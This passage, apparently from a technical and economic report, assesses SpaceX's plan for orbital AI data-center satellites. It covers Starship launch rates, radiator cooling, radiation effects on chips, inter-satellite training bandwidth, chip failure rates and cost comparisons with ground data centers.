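| Replace a fifth of a million AI1s, at 1.7 tons each | 340,000 | 3,400 (9 a day) | 1,700 (5 a day) |
| Add 100 GW, at 100 kW per ton | 1,000,000 | 10,000 (27 a day) | 5,000 (14 a day) |
| Add 100 GW, at AI1's 70 kW per ton | 1,430,000 | 14,300 (39 a day) | 7,100 (20 a day) |

In 2025, SpaceX launched about 2,200 metric tons on about 165 Falcon flights. Just maintaining a million AI1s would mean lifting more than 150 times that mass each year. Because Starship carries much more than a Falcon 9, this would take only 10 to 21 times as many flights as in 2025.

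These are minimum numbers. Starship's 100 metric tons is a theoretical capacity, and a rocket generally carries less to a high Sun-synchronous orbit than to a low one. Folded satellites might also fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit.

To meet its goal of adding 100 GW a year, SpaceX would need either much more powerful satellites or permission for more than a million of them. Each 100 GW would take about 830,000 AI1 satellites, so SpaceX would reach the million-satellite limit in just over 14 months. At that rate, if each satellite lasted five years, it would eventually have more than four million in orbit. Its prospectus mentions "potentially millions of satellites", so it may be planning to request a higher limit.

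### Is Starship ready?

Starship first flew in 2023 but didn't reach orbit until September 2026. It has two parts, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage that carries the satellites. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again.

| Test flight | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | May | First flight of the third version of Starship |
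| 13 | July 24 | Released its first working Starlink V3 satellites, on a flight that didn't reach orbit |
| 14 | September 28 | Reached orbit and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, but ended early after an engine failure |
| 15 | November 13–14 | Released 26 more satellites; the booster missed its catch, but the tower caught the upper stage |

On Flight 13, some of the booster's engines failed to restart for its landing in the sea (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*). On Flight 14, an upper-stage engine shut down too soon during the climb. SpaceX cut short the planned 10-hour mission (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*).

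Starship Flight 15 was SpaceX's first attempt to catch both the booster and the upper stage on one flight. The booster splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico instead of returning to the tower, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The upper stage stayed in orbit and came back the next day. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that the flight lasted 22.5 hours.

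The November catch is the best news so far for the satellite plan, which depends on reusing the whole rocket. SpaceX had caught boosters before, but recovering an upper stage from orbit is harder because it returns much faster and gets much hotter.

SpaceX still has to catch Starship's booster and upper stage on the same flight, and fly a recovered upper stage again without extensive repairs. It first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. A similar gap would put the first reuse of a Starship upper stage in 2028, although SpaceX has far more experience now and may well be quicker.

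Starship has also carried much less than its target. SpaceX expects a full load to be up to 60 V3 satellites, but the two orbital flights carried 26 each. If 60 satellites would weigh 100 metric tons, each load weighed about 43 tons. SpaceX may have been cautious on test flights, so these loads are weak evidence of what the rocket can eventually lift.

Starship's flight rate falls even further short of what the plan requires. The time between flights fell from 66 days before Flight 14 to 46 days before Flight 15, but launching a million satellites would take at least five flights a day.

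### Chips and factories

If each satellite carried 72 GPUs, replacing 200,000 satellites a year would take 14.4 million GPUs, about 44 times as many as Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Terafab, the chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, has a long-term goal of one terawatt of computing hardware a year, ten times what SpaceX wants to launch annually.

SpaceX and Tesla announced Terafab in March, and Intel joined in April. According to the prospectus, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed on a general framework by June but hadn't settled any specific projects, timelines or budgets. Tom's Hardware nevertheless wrote that month that SpaceX was already building Terafab.

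The first satellites can use Nvidia's chips, so they don't depend on Terafab. SpaceX could probably equip a few hundred satellites with chips meant for its data centers on the ground, but it couldn't equip hundreds of thousands that way.

SpaceX plans to build the satellites in Bastrop, Texas, at a factory called Gigasat. Tech Times reported that the site covers more than 1,000 acres and has room for over 11 million square feet of buildings. SpaceX also plans to make solar cells there, starting from raw silicon ingots. It would need a lot of them, because the panels on 200,000 AI1s would have a combined output of 30 GW.

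SpaceX says Gigasat could start producing and deploying "thousands of AI satellites" as soon as late 2027. Several thousand would be enough to match Colossus II. This plan is more believable than the plans for Terafab because SpaceX has already built satellites in large numbers. But Gigasat would have to grow far beyond its initial output to produce 550 satellites a day.

### When will the first satellites fly?

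At the end of September, Griessel reported that SpaceX aimed to launch the first AI satellites in 2027, earlier than the 2028 date in the prospectus. Griessel cited remarks by SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, at a Goldman Sachs conference, and described the 2027 target as sooner than many people expected.

The two dates probably refer to different things. Tech Times had already reported in June that SpaceX planned to launch two AI1 prototypes in early 2027. SpaceX could test those in 2027 and begin building the constellation in 2028, so Johnsen's remarks aren't good evidence that the schedule has moved up. The late 2027 date for Gigasat is only a few months more ambitious than the prospectus.

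SpaceX could launch the prototypes on a Falcon 9, without waiting for Starship to become fully reusable, if they fold up small enough to fit. Each weighs around two tons, well within the rocket's lifting capacity. A launch in early 2027 would therefore test whether AI1 works, but not whether SpaceX can launch thousands of the satellites.

SpaceX expects to rely on data centers on Earth for now. Johnsen's target was 5 to 10 GW of them by 2027, equivalent to 42,000 to 83,000 AI1 satellites. The FCC licence also leaves plenty of room for delays, since SpaceX has until 2033 to deploy the first satellites, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

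## Can the satellites be cooled, connected and kept working?

Google studied AI computing in orbit in 2025 and found that basic physics doesn't rule it out. But cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability remain hard engineering problems, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025). SpaceX faces the same problems with AI1. Each satellite would have to shed about 120 kilowatts of heat without air or water, run ordinary chips while exposed to radiation, and work for about five years without a technician.

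Chipmakers have started to design for these conditions. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computers that it and SpaceX had redesigned for space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The system, Kyber Galaxy, packs 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors into a third of their normal size, and SpaceX plans to launch it in 2027, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026).

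### Getting rid of heat

Computers are hard to cool in space, even though space is cold. On the ground, a data center passes its heat to air or water, which carry it away. A satellite has neither around it, so it can lose heat only by giving off infrared light.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat a surface sheds this way:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator with the same area and temperature would emit.

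At 370 K (97°C), a perfect radiator sheds about 1,060 watts per square meter. AI1's average load of 120 kilowatts would therefore need about 113 square meters of emitting surface. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so a panel half that size would be enough. At 300 K (27°C), each square meter sheds only 459 watts, and the satellite would need 261 square meters of emitting surface. The required area more than doubles because radiated heat is proportional to the fourth power of absolute temperature.

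Real radiators emit less heat than ideal ones, and they also absorb heat from the Earth. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) assumes an emissivity of 0.92. Its figures imply that the infrared light the Earth emits adds about 34 watts per square meter to a panel 600 km up. The table includes both corrections.

| Radiator temperature | Perfect radiator, watts per m² | Surface needed for 120 kW | With both corrections, watts per m² | Surface needed for 120 kW |
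|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 K (97°C) | 1,063 | 113 m² | 944 | 127 m² |
| 318 K (45°C) | 581 | 207 m² | 500 | 240 m² |
| 300 K (27°C) | 459 | 261 m² | 388 | 309 m² |

Sunlight could add far more heat. A radiator that faced the Sun and absorbed a fifth of the light would take in about 270 watts per square meter, most of what it could shed at 300 K. AI1's radiator would therefore stand edge-on to the Sun.

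Musk argued in January that GPUs are designed to work at 370 K (97°C). Van Berkel assumed that temperature and a perfect radiator, and concluded that a 100-kilowatt satellite could plausibly be cooled without pumps. But a chip is always hotter than the liquid that cools it, and the liquid is hotter than the radiator. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's Rubin GPUs reach 85°C to 90°C when their coolant is at 45°C. They think the coolant can't go above about 60°C without forcing the chips to slow down. The first row of the table is therefore too optimistic for today's hardware.

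AI1's radiator would have 220 square meters of surface, counting both faces. With the same corrections, it would settle at about 52°C while shedding the average load of 120 kilowatts, which leaves some margin. At the peak of 150 kilowatts, it would reach about 69°C. A short peak would be fine, but during a long one the chips might have to slow down unless SpaceX and Nvidia have found a way to run them with hotter coolant.

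A more cautious design would use a bigger radiator. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows 2,500 square meters of radiator per megawatt of computing. That is 300 square meters for AI1's average load, about a third more than the two faces of its radiator provide.

A rack of GPUs can therefore be cooled in space, but the radiator is a large and heavy part of the satellite. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that the radiators are among the heaviest components of Google's small test satellite. AI1 also has to pump liquid through its radiator for years, and a leak or a failed pump could shut down all of its chips at once.

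### Putting the chips behind the solar cells

Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin propose doing away with the separate radiator. Each of their panels would have solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and a small computer in between. A square meter of solar cells produces up to about 370 watts, and a square meter of radiator can shed roughly that much heat at close to room temperature, so the back of each panel is about big enough to cool the chips that the front powers.

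Each panel would be 1.7 meters square and supply 1 kilowatt to a computer module measuring 7 by 20 centimeters. A sealed, flat chamber behind the module would spread the heat. Water evaporates where the chamber touches the module, the vapor moves to cooler parts and condenses, and a wick draws the water back without a pump.

The chips would run at about 40°C, which also saves power. By the same estimate, chips with 60°C coolant need about a third more energy than chips on a 35°C panel to produce each token (a word or part of a word in a language model's output).

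A full satellite would have 16,000 panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 km long. It would provide 16 megawatts and weigh 150 metric tons. That is about 107 kilowatts per ton, compared with 70 for AI1. The startup Sophia Space is working on similar tiles.

The physics looks sound, but almost every part would have to be custom-made. The energy savings are extrapolated from one published operating point for Nvidia's chips and would need to be confirmed by experiment. Spreading chips over kilometers also makes it harder for them to work together. AI1 is somewhat less efficient, but its layout is closer to that of existing satellites, so it could probably be made to work sooner.

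### Radiation

Radiation affects chips in two ways. Charged particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which can ruin the chip over the years. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1, so that the chip still works but uses a wrong number.

Satellite makers often use radiation-hardened chips, but these are several generations behind ordinary chips, and van Berkel rules them out for affordable AI. The satellite plan therefore depends on how well ordinary AI chips withstand radiation.

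*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Google engineers ran AI workloads on one of the company's AI chips, a Trillium TPU (tensor processing unit), while a proton beam hit it at the University of California, Davis. They expected a chip in Sun-synchronous orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads in five years.

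| What happened in the beam | Dose | Equivalent time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| The chip made an error without any warning | Every 17 rads, on average | 6 weeks |
| The chip's memory reported an error it couldn't correct | Every 44 rads | 3.5 months |
| The host computer's memory caused a crash or restart | Every 400 rads | 2.7 years |
| The host computer's processor caused a crash or restart | Every 450 rads | 3 years |
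| The chip's memory began to behave irregularly | 2,000 rads in total | 13 years |
| The test reached its highest dose without permanent failure | 15,000 rads in total | 100 years |

Lasting damage seems minor, since even the most sensitive part withstood almost three times the five-year dose. The errors matter more. If a chip answered one request per second, about one answer in three million would be corrupted. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered this probably acceptable for inference, and most chatbot users would be far more likely to notice the model's ordinary mistakes.

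Training is more vulnerable to errors because an error on one chip can spread into the model all the chips are training. If Nvidia's GPUs are as sensitive as Google's TPU, one AI1 with 72 GPUs would have an unnoticed error about every 14 hours, and 8,000 AI1s training a model together would have one about every six seconds. Many of these errors might be harmless, and chips on the ground make unnoticed errors too. The engineers said the effect on training needed more study.

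Software can catch some of the errors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including error-correcting memory, repeating the most important calculations, checking outputs for nonsense, and saving progress often so a job can restart. Repeating calculations uses computing power, so an operator would want to do it only where an error could be serious.

Google's test is good evidence, but its scope was narrow. It used protons but not the heavier cosmic rays that also hit satellites, and it didn't include Nvidia's chips. SpaceX would put half its satellites at around 950 to 1,000 km, where radiation is stronger than at the 650 km in Google's design. Thicker shielding would help, but 10 millimeters of aluminum already weighs 27 kilograms per square meter.

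### Why training is harder to move than inference

Inference needs little traffic between racks, because a large model can often fit on one. Text answers are also easy to send down to Earth. Gaalema and colleagues calculated that 512 of their panels could hold 256 conversations at once, producing 553 tokens a second in each. At about four bytes a token, that is 4.5 megabits a second, roughly the data rate of one high-definition video stream. Pictures and video would need much more bandwidth.

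Training a large model takes thousands of racks working together:

1. Each rack holds a copy of the model and processes a different piece of the training data.
2. Each rack works out how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior.
3. The racks exchange these adjustments and average them, so that every copy stays the same.
4. They repeat the process with new data, over and over, for months.

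The third step is the problem in orbit. Under van Berkel's assumptions, about 12 terabytes must cross the network in every round for a model with a trillion parameters. He compared 8,000 satellites, each about as powerful as a rack, to a 1-gigawatt data center with 8,000 racks. He tried arranging the satellites in a flat grid and in a cube, linked by lasers as fast as Starlink's.

| | 8,000 racks on the ground | 8,000 satellites in a grid | 8,000 satellites in a cube |
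|---|---|---|---|
| Power of each | 120 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW |
| Speed of each link | 100 gigabytes a second | 12.5 gigabytes a second | 12.5 gigabytes a second |
| Data that can pass between two halves of the network | 28,800 terabytes a second | 2.25 terabytes a second | 10 terabytes a second |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

The ground network is thousands of times faster, mainly because each rack has 72 links to the rest of it. A satellite has four or six lasers, each pointing at a neighbor, so data for a distant satellite has to pass through many others.

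For inference, van Berkel found no penalty as long as each model fits on one satellite. Speed then depends on the memory inside the satellite, as it does in a rack.

In van Berkel's model, training slowed down by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He estimated that the racks on the ground need about 3 milliseconds to do the calculations for one round and less than half a millisecond to exchange the results. The satellites could calculate about as fast, but the exchange would take 1.2 seconds in the cube and 5.3 seconds in the grid, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. He estimated that training costs would rise more than a hundredfold, but called his model crude.

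He assumes the machines process a million tokens per round, or only 125 per rack, which may make orbit look worse than it is. If developers could use ten million without harming the model, the satellites would calculate for ten times as long between exchanges, and the penalty would shrink to about a tenth. But he argues that training stops working well if the rounds get too big.

Faster lasers would help even more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think a link could carry about 10 terabits a second, a hundred times as much as Starlink's, if the satellites fly close together. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and after 5,000 km it is almost 200 meters wide, so a 10-centimeter telescope catches very little of it. Within about 300 km, the telescope can catch enough light to use the same fast equipment as data centers on the ground. The team sent 800 gigabits a second each way on a laboratory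 bench.

Google's example design has 81 satellites within 1 km of a central one, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Neighboring satellites in the Sun-synchronous rings of SpaceX's example layout would be farther apart, at about 4 km, but still well within range for this kind of link between satellites.

With both improvements, the cube could in theory exchange data in less time than each round of calculations took. But common methods of averaging send the data across the network several times, and the delays would remain. The cube's 48,000 laser beams would also have to stay locked on their targets while some satellites failed. Van Berkel thinks that competitive training in orbit isn't credible within three years and that even ten is optimistic. The three-year forecast is convincing, but the ten-year one is more doubtful because it depends on how far lasers and training methods improve.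 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point to research on training with less communication, while van Berkel sees no obvious replacement for the averaging step.

This hardly affects SpaceX's first plans, since the company's example of work for the satellites is inference. But it limits the larger claim that satellites could replace data centers on Earth, because AI developers would still need big data centers on the ground for training.

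### Chips that nobody can repair

On the ground, technicians replace failed chips by hand, which is cheap and fairly simple, but nobody can do that on thousands of separate satellites. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) reports that Axiom Space, which is developing a space station, argues that regular crewed flights could bring repairs and upgrades to orbital computers. That might work for computers on a station, but AI1 satellites would be spread around the Earth. Turyshev assumes that operators will replace whole satellites instead.

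AI chips fail fairly often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It blamed 148 of them on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory. At that rate, about 9% of the GPUs would fail in a year. Some of those GPUs probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failures was likely lower.

The table shows what different failure rates would do to a fleet over five years if no one repaired anything.

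| GPUs that fail permanently each year | Still working after five years | Average working over the five years | GPUs needed at launch to have 72 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 93% | 84 |
| 5% | 77% | 88% | 93 |
| 9% | 62% | 80% | 115 |

Even at 9%, the fleet would deliver four-fifths of the computing it would have provided without failures. SpaceX could make up the difference by launching a quarter more chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call such spare capacity the simplest solution. The losses would also be heaviest when the chips are about five years old and worth much less than new ones.

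At an average failure rate of 3% a year, an AI1 satellite would lose about two of its 72 GPUs in the first year, and at 9% it would lose six or seven. The satellite would get only a little slower if the remaining GPUs could share the work. But if a large model needs nearly all 72, a few failures could stop the satellite from running it. SpaceX would need spare GPUs on board or software that can move the work around.

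Other failures, such as those in the power supply or cooling pumps, would disable a whole satellite. A large fleet can tolerate these more easily. By Turyshev's figures, losing one 100-kilowatt satellite would reduce a 1-gigawatt fleet's computing power by only 0.01%. A design flaw shared by every satellite would be much worse, because SpaceX might not discover it until thousands were in orbit.

SpaceX could lower the failure rate by running each rack on the ground for a few weeks before launch, since electronics often fail early in their lives. Cooler chips should also last longer. But the stresses of launch and orbit could raise the failure rate, so rates measured on the ground are only a starting point. SpaceX needs data from chips that have spent years in orbit.

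### What chips in orbit have shown so far

Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 GPU in November 2025. The H100 is a powerful data-center chip, and Nvidia said it offered 100 times as much GPU computing as anything previously in orbit. In December, Starcloud used it to run Gemma, a Google language model, and to train nanoGPT, a very small one, the first time a chip of this kind had done either in space.

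Starcloud's satellite showed that an ordinary data-center GPU can survive a launch and do useful work in orbit. Training nanoGPT did little to test networking, though, because the whole job fits on one chip. Starcloud has since ordered Starlink lasers for its next 25 satellites, which should test it better.

Google launched its own test satellite, built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, on October 1, 2026. It has four TPUs and up to 1 kilowatt of solar power. About four weeks later, Google's announcement, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026), described a haiku written by Gemma as the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit.

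The satellite can use only one of its TPUs at a time, and only briefly. Haslam (2026), in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, reported before the launch that overheating would limit each run to 15 minutes, and Rojas also blamed heat. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, gave a limit of about 20 minutes and blamed a shortage of power. Both heat and power may limit the runs. A Google employee said the model ran on stored solar energy, which suggests that power does.

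Google designed this satellite as what project leader Travis Beals called "a very minimal test", so these short runs don't show that cooling a bigger one is impossible. But AI1 would have to do far more, running 72 GPUs at 120 kilowatts around the clock. Google plans to study how its chips handle heat and radiation over a one-year mission, then launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them.

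### Which problems are left?

| Problem | State of the solution | Evidence that would help next |
|---|---|---|
| Shedding AI1's average heat load | Solved in principle | A full rack running in orbit for weeks without overheating |
| Radiation damage and errors during inference | Solved in principle | Error counts from Nvidia GPUs in orbit, especially near 1,000 km |
| Carrying text questions and answers | Solved in principle | Heavy AI traffic over Starlink |
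| Large radiators and shielding | Costly | The finished weight of AI1 |
| Failed chips | Costly if few fail, otherwise open | Several years of failure records from orbit |
| Training large models across satellites | Open | Many satellites training one model together over fast lasers |

The AI1 prototypes planned for 2027 should show within weeks whether the radiator can handle the heat from a full rack. Failure rates will take much longer to measure. If SpaceX starts launching thousands of satellites in 2028, it will have to commit to the design before any AI1 has completed a five-year life.

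## Would computing in orbit cost less than on the ground?

Computing in orbit would cost more than on the ground at today's launch prices. Recent estimates put AI computing in orbit at 2.5 to more than 4 times the cost on the ground. Forecasts for the 2030s range from slightly cheaper than on the ground to 80% more expensive. They differ mainly in their assumptions about launch prices, satellite weight and how long the chips will keep working.

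### What a gigawatt costs on the ground

Van Berkel estimates that a 1 GW data center costs about $0.9 billion a year to run and $35 billion to $60 billion to build. He assigns $12 billion to $20 billion of that construction cost to computing hardware, which looks too low. Epoch AI, whose data he used, estimates that a typical data center costs $44 billion, with $30 billion going to chips, servers and networking and $14 billion to the building, land, power equipment and cooling.

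Electricity makes up about two-thirds of the running costs. Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the computers use 71% of their maximum power on average. If the price of electricity doubled, the data center would cost another $3 billion over five years.

*To Boldly Go*, a cost study from SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), assumes that a data center's building lasts 15 years and its chips last five. Over five years, an owner therefore uses up the chips' whole useful life but only a third of the building's.

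### What orbit removes and what it adds

Moving to orbit removes the cost of the building, land, grid connection, cooling plant and electricity, which together come to about $9 billion over five years. Cooling is a small part of that. The investment firm Bernstein puts it at about 4% of the cost of a data center, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Satellites also need radiators in place of the cooling plant.

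In return, SpaceX has to pay for satellites and launches. It also needs more spare chips because nobody can replace the ones that fail in orbit. Nishball and colleagues allow for 20% spares in orbit and up to 5% on the ground. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026) allows $8 million per megawatt for the satellites, or $8 billion for a gigawatt.

The table combines these figures, using Musk's target weight of 10,000 metric tons per gigawatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, which is far below today's price.

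| Cost of 1 GW over five years | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30.0 billion | $30.0 billion |
| Spare chips | $1.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| A third of the building, land, power equipment and cooling | $4.7 billion | – |
| Electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes | $4.5 billion | – |
| Satellites, without their chips | – | $8.0 billion |
| Launch | – | $2.0 billion |
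| Total | $40.7 billion | $46.0 billion |

Even with cheap launches and light satellites, computing in orbit costs 13% more than on the ground. Free launches would lower the orbital total to $44 billion, still more than the ground total. To match the cost on the ground, SpaceX would also need cheaper satellites or fewer spare chips.

Some of the simplifications favor orbit. The table leaves out the satellites' running costs, but someone has to control them and manage their links to the ground. Nishball and colleagues expect this to cost $0.15 per GPU-hour by the mid-2030s, compared with $0.21 for running a data center on the ground in 2026. Including the satellites' running costs would add about $3 billion to the orbital total.

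The table also leaves out interest. Including it at the same rate for both would make orbit slightly more competitive, since the owner of a building has to finance it for 15 years. But investors would probably want a higher return from an untested satellite business. Nishball and colleagues assume 15% a year at first, compared with 10.3% on the ground, which makes nearly identical computers cost about 10% more per hour in orbit.

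Orbit compares better on cost if the alternative is an expensive site on the ground. Forethought expects a ground data center powered only by solar panels and batteries to cost about $5 billion extra, which would almost close the cost gap with orbit.

Even if satellites and launches were free and chips failed no more often than on the ground, computing in orbit would cost about $31.5 billion. That is only 23% less than computing on the ground, because the chips would still cost $30 billion.

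### How launch price and weight change the result

Launching 10,000 tons costs $2 billion at $200 per kilogram, but $27 billion at the $2,700 per kilogram usually quoted for SpaceX's Falcon 9. The higher price would bring the orbital total to $71 billion.

Published figures for launching a kilogram on the Falcon 9 vary a lot. Bain, a consultancy, gives a cost of about $600, while Nishball and colleagues give $1,400 to $1,800. Turyshev's comparison implies a public price of about $3,400. The figures probably differ partly because some reflect what SpaceX spends on a launch and others what it charges customers. SpaceX would launch its own satellites at cost, so the lower figures are more relevant to Starmind than to a competitor's plan.

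Estimates of weight vary even more than 10,000 tons against AI1's 14,300 would suggest.

| Metric tons per GW | Where the weight comes from | Launch at $100/kg | At $200/kg | At $1,500/kg | At $2,700/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Musk's target | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $15 billion | $27 billion |
| 14,300 | AI1, at 70 kW per ton | $1.4 billion | $2.9 billion | $21 billion | $39 billion |
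| 20,000 | Implied by BCG's launch costs | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $30 billion | $54 billion |
| 41,400 | Main design in *The $200/kg Threshold* | $4.1 billion | $8.3 billion | $62 billion | $112 billion |

Turyshev's range is 34,000 to 59,000 tons. In his main example, the solar panels and radiators alone weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, about twice as much per kilowatt as the whole of AI1.

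SpaceX may have found a way to make everything much lighter, but its figure deserves some suspicion. The newest solar panels on the International Space Station produce about 62 watts per kilogram, according to Gaalema and colleagues. AI1 would have to produce at least 70 watts per kilogram of the entire satellite, including its computers and radiator. Gaalema and colleagues' own design meets Musk's target because it assumes panels that produce about 500 watts per kilogram. They think panels could eventually reach that level, but such panels don't exist yet.

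Weight matters much less when launches are cheap. Increasing the weight from 10,000 to 41,400 tons adds $85 billion to the launch cost at $2,700 per kilogram, but only $3 billion at $100. But a heavier satellite would probably also cost more to build.

### What does a Starship launch cost?

SpaceX hasn't yet flown Starship often enough, or with enough cargo, for anyone to know what a routine launch costs. Forethought bases its estimate on $90 million to build the whole rocket and up to $5 million per flight for fuel, operations and repairs. It assumes each flight carries 150 to 200 tons. The last column gives the cost per kilogram for a 100-ton load, which is closer to what SpaceX expects from the current version of Starship.

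| Flights before SpaceX replaces the rocket | Cost per flight | Per kilogram, Forethought's loads | Per kilogram, 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 million | $475 | $950 |
| 10 for the booster, 1 for the upper stage | $41 million | $228 | $410 |
| 10 | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| 25 | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| 100 | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

Starship currently costs much more than this. Launching the November flight's load of about 43 tons cost roughly $2,200 per kilogram by Forethought's figures, excluding development costs and assuming SpaceX never reuses either part of the rocket. A Falcon 9 launch costs no more than that per kilogram.

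Reusing Starship ten times would greatly reduce launch costs, and most of the savings come from those early reuses. Falcon 9 boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record is 33, according to Forethought. But SpaceX discards Falcon 9's upper stage after each flight, so the booster's record is weak evidence of how often the company can reuse Starship's upper stage.

Independent forecasters generally expect slower progress than SpaceX does. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google found that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubles. For that trend to bring the price below $200 by about 2035, Starship would have to make around 180 flights a year. With 70% fewer flights, the price would fall to $300. The Google team also calculated that using each part of Starship 100 times, as SpaceX aims to do, would cut the cost to $15 per kilogram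 or less.

The Google team also calculated that a launch would cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram if the rocket is used ten times. SpaceX could charge customers nearly $250 per kilogram if it kept its profit margin at 75%, the highest estimate. Computing in orbit could therefore become affordable for SpaceX years before Google, which would have to buy launches from SpaceX or wait for another company to build a similar rocket.

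### Why the chips matter so much

Chips are the largest cost both in orbit and on the ground, so a data center in orbit has to get at least as much work out of them as one on the ground does. Anything that shortens the chips' useful life can easily cost more than cheap launches save.

This table starts from the orbital total of $46 billion and changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Change | Effect on the five-year cost in orbit |
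|---|---|
| Launch costs $1,500 per kilogram instead of $200 | +$13 billion |
| Satellites weigh 41,400 tons per GW instead of 10,000 | +$6 billion |
| Both of these | +$60 billion |
| Satellites and chips last four years instead of five | +$11.5 billion |
| Satellites and chips last three years | +$31 billion |
| Satellites cost half as much to build | −$4 billion |
| Satellites last ten years and robots replace the chips after five | −$5 billion, before paying for the robots and their launches |

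Launch price matters most now, especially if the satellites are heavy. Once SpaceX can launch for around $200 per kilogram, how long the chips last will matter more. If they lasted four years instead of five, the added cost would equal that of a $1,150 per kilogram rise in the launch price. This slightly overstates the loss, because chips do their least valuable work in their last year, when newer ones are much better.

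How long the computers last also affects the cost of data centers on the ground. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, including financing, but $13 billion if the computers last only three years and $7 billion if they last seven. However, the owner of a building can install new chips and keep using the same power and cooling equipment, while a satellite operator has to buy all of that again.

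Turyshev calculated that if each satellite has a 10% chance of failing every year, early failures raise the cost of the computing that satellites deliver by 27% over five years. A 20% chance raises it by 58%.

He also considered aging. If new chips improve by 20% a year, a satellite falls behind even if it never breaks. Combined with a 10% failure rate, this raises the cost by 93%. But chips on the ground also fall behind unless the owner replaces them early. Aging alone would add 58% in either place, so orbit's disadvantage in this example is about 22%.

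Delays also add to the cost. At $30 billion for five years of use, the chips for 1 GW lose about $500 million of their value for every month they sit in a factory or wait for a rocket. That is like adding $50 per kilogram to the launch price. If SpaceX needed three extra months to test chips, fit them into satellites and launch them, it would lose most of the savings from cutting launch prices from $250 to $100 per kilogram.

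Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) argues that rising costs on the ground will make orbit more competitive. Brendan Burke, a research director at the firm, estimates that a data center costs about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, excluding chips. He notes that Nvidia's guidance points to a total of $100 per watt for future data centers. But that total includes chips, and if their price is driving the increase, data centers in orbit will get more expensive by the same amount. Only higher prices for power, land, construction or cooling on the ground would help SpaceX.

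### Where "three times the cost" comes from

In mid-2026, two consultancies estimated that computing in orbit would cost about three times as much as on the ground. One of them, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), estimated that a megawatt of computing would cost $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. BCG describes this as a premium of 2.5 to 3 times.

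BCG's totals are much higher than the five-year totals above because they cover several generations of chips. They also suggest that launch isn't the main problem, since it makes up about a fifth of BCG's orbital cost while GPUs make up about half. The GPUs in orbit therefore cost at least $330 million per megawatt, which is more than the total cost on the ground. BCG must be assuming that an operator in orbit buys many more GPUs, probably because one satellite failure can waste all the chips on board.

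BCG expects computing in orbit to cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if launch prices fall by two-thirds, satellites weigh half as much and 30% of them fail. If only 10% fail, it would cost 1.5 times as much. If Starship achieves everything SpaceX hopes for, satellites are larger and 5% fail, computing in orbit would still cost 1.1 times as much.

In the other estimate, published on June 18, the energy specialist Wood Mackenzie (2026) put the cost of a 1 GW orbital data center at $170 billion, more than three times the cost on the ground. Satellites and launches make up about 60% of that. Orbital costs would have to fall by 70%, to about $51 billion, to match the ground. The remaining 40% is about $68 billion, so orbit would still cost more even if satellites and launches were free.

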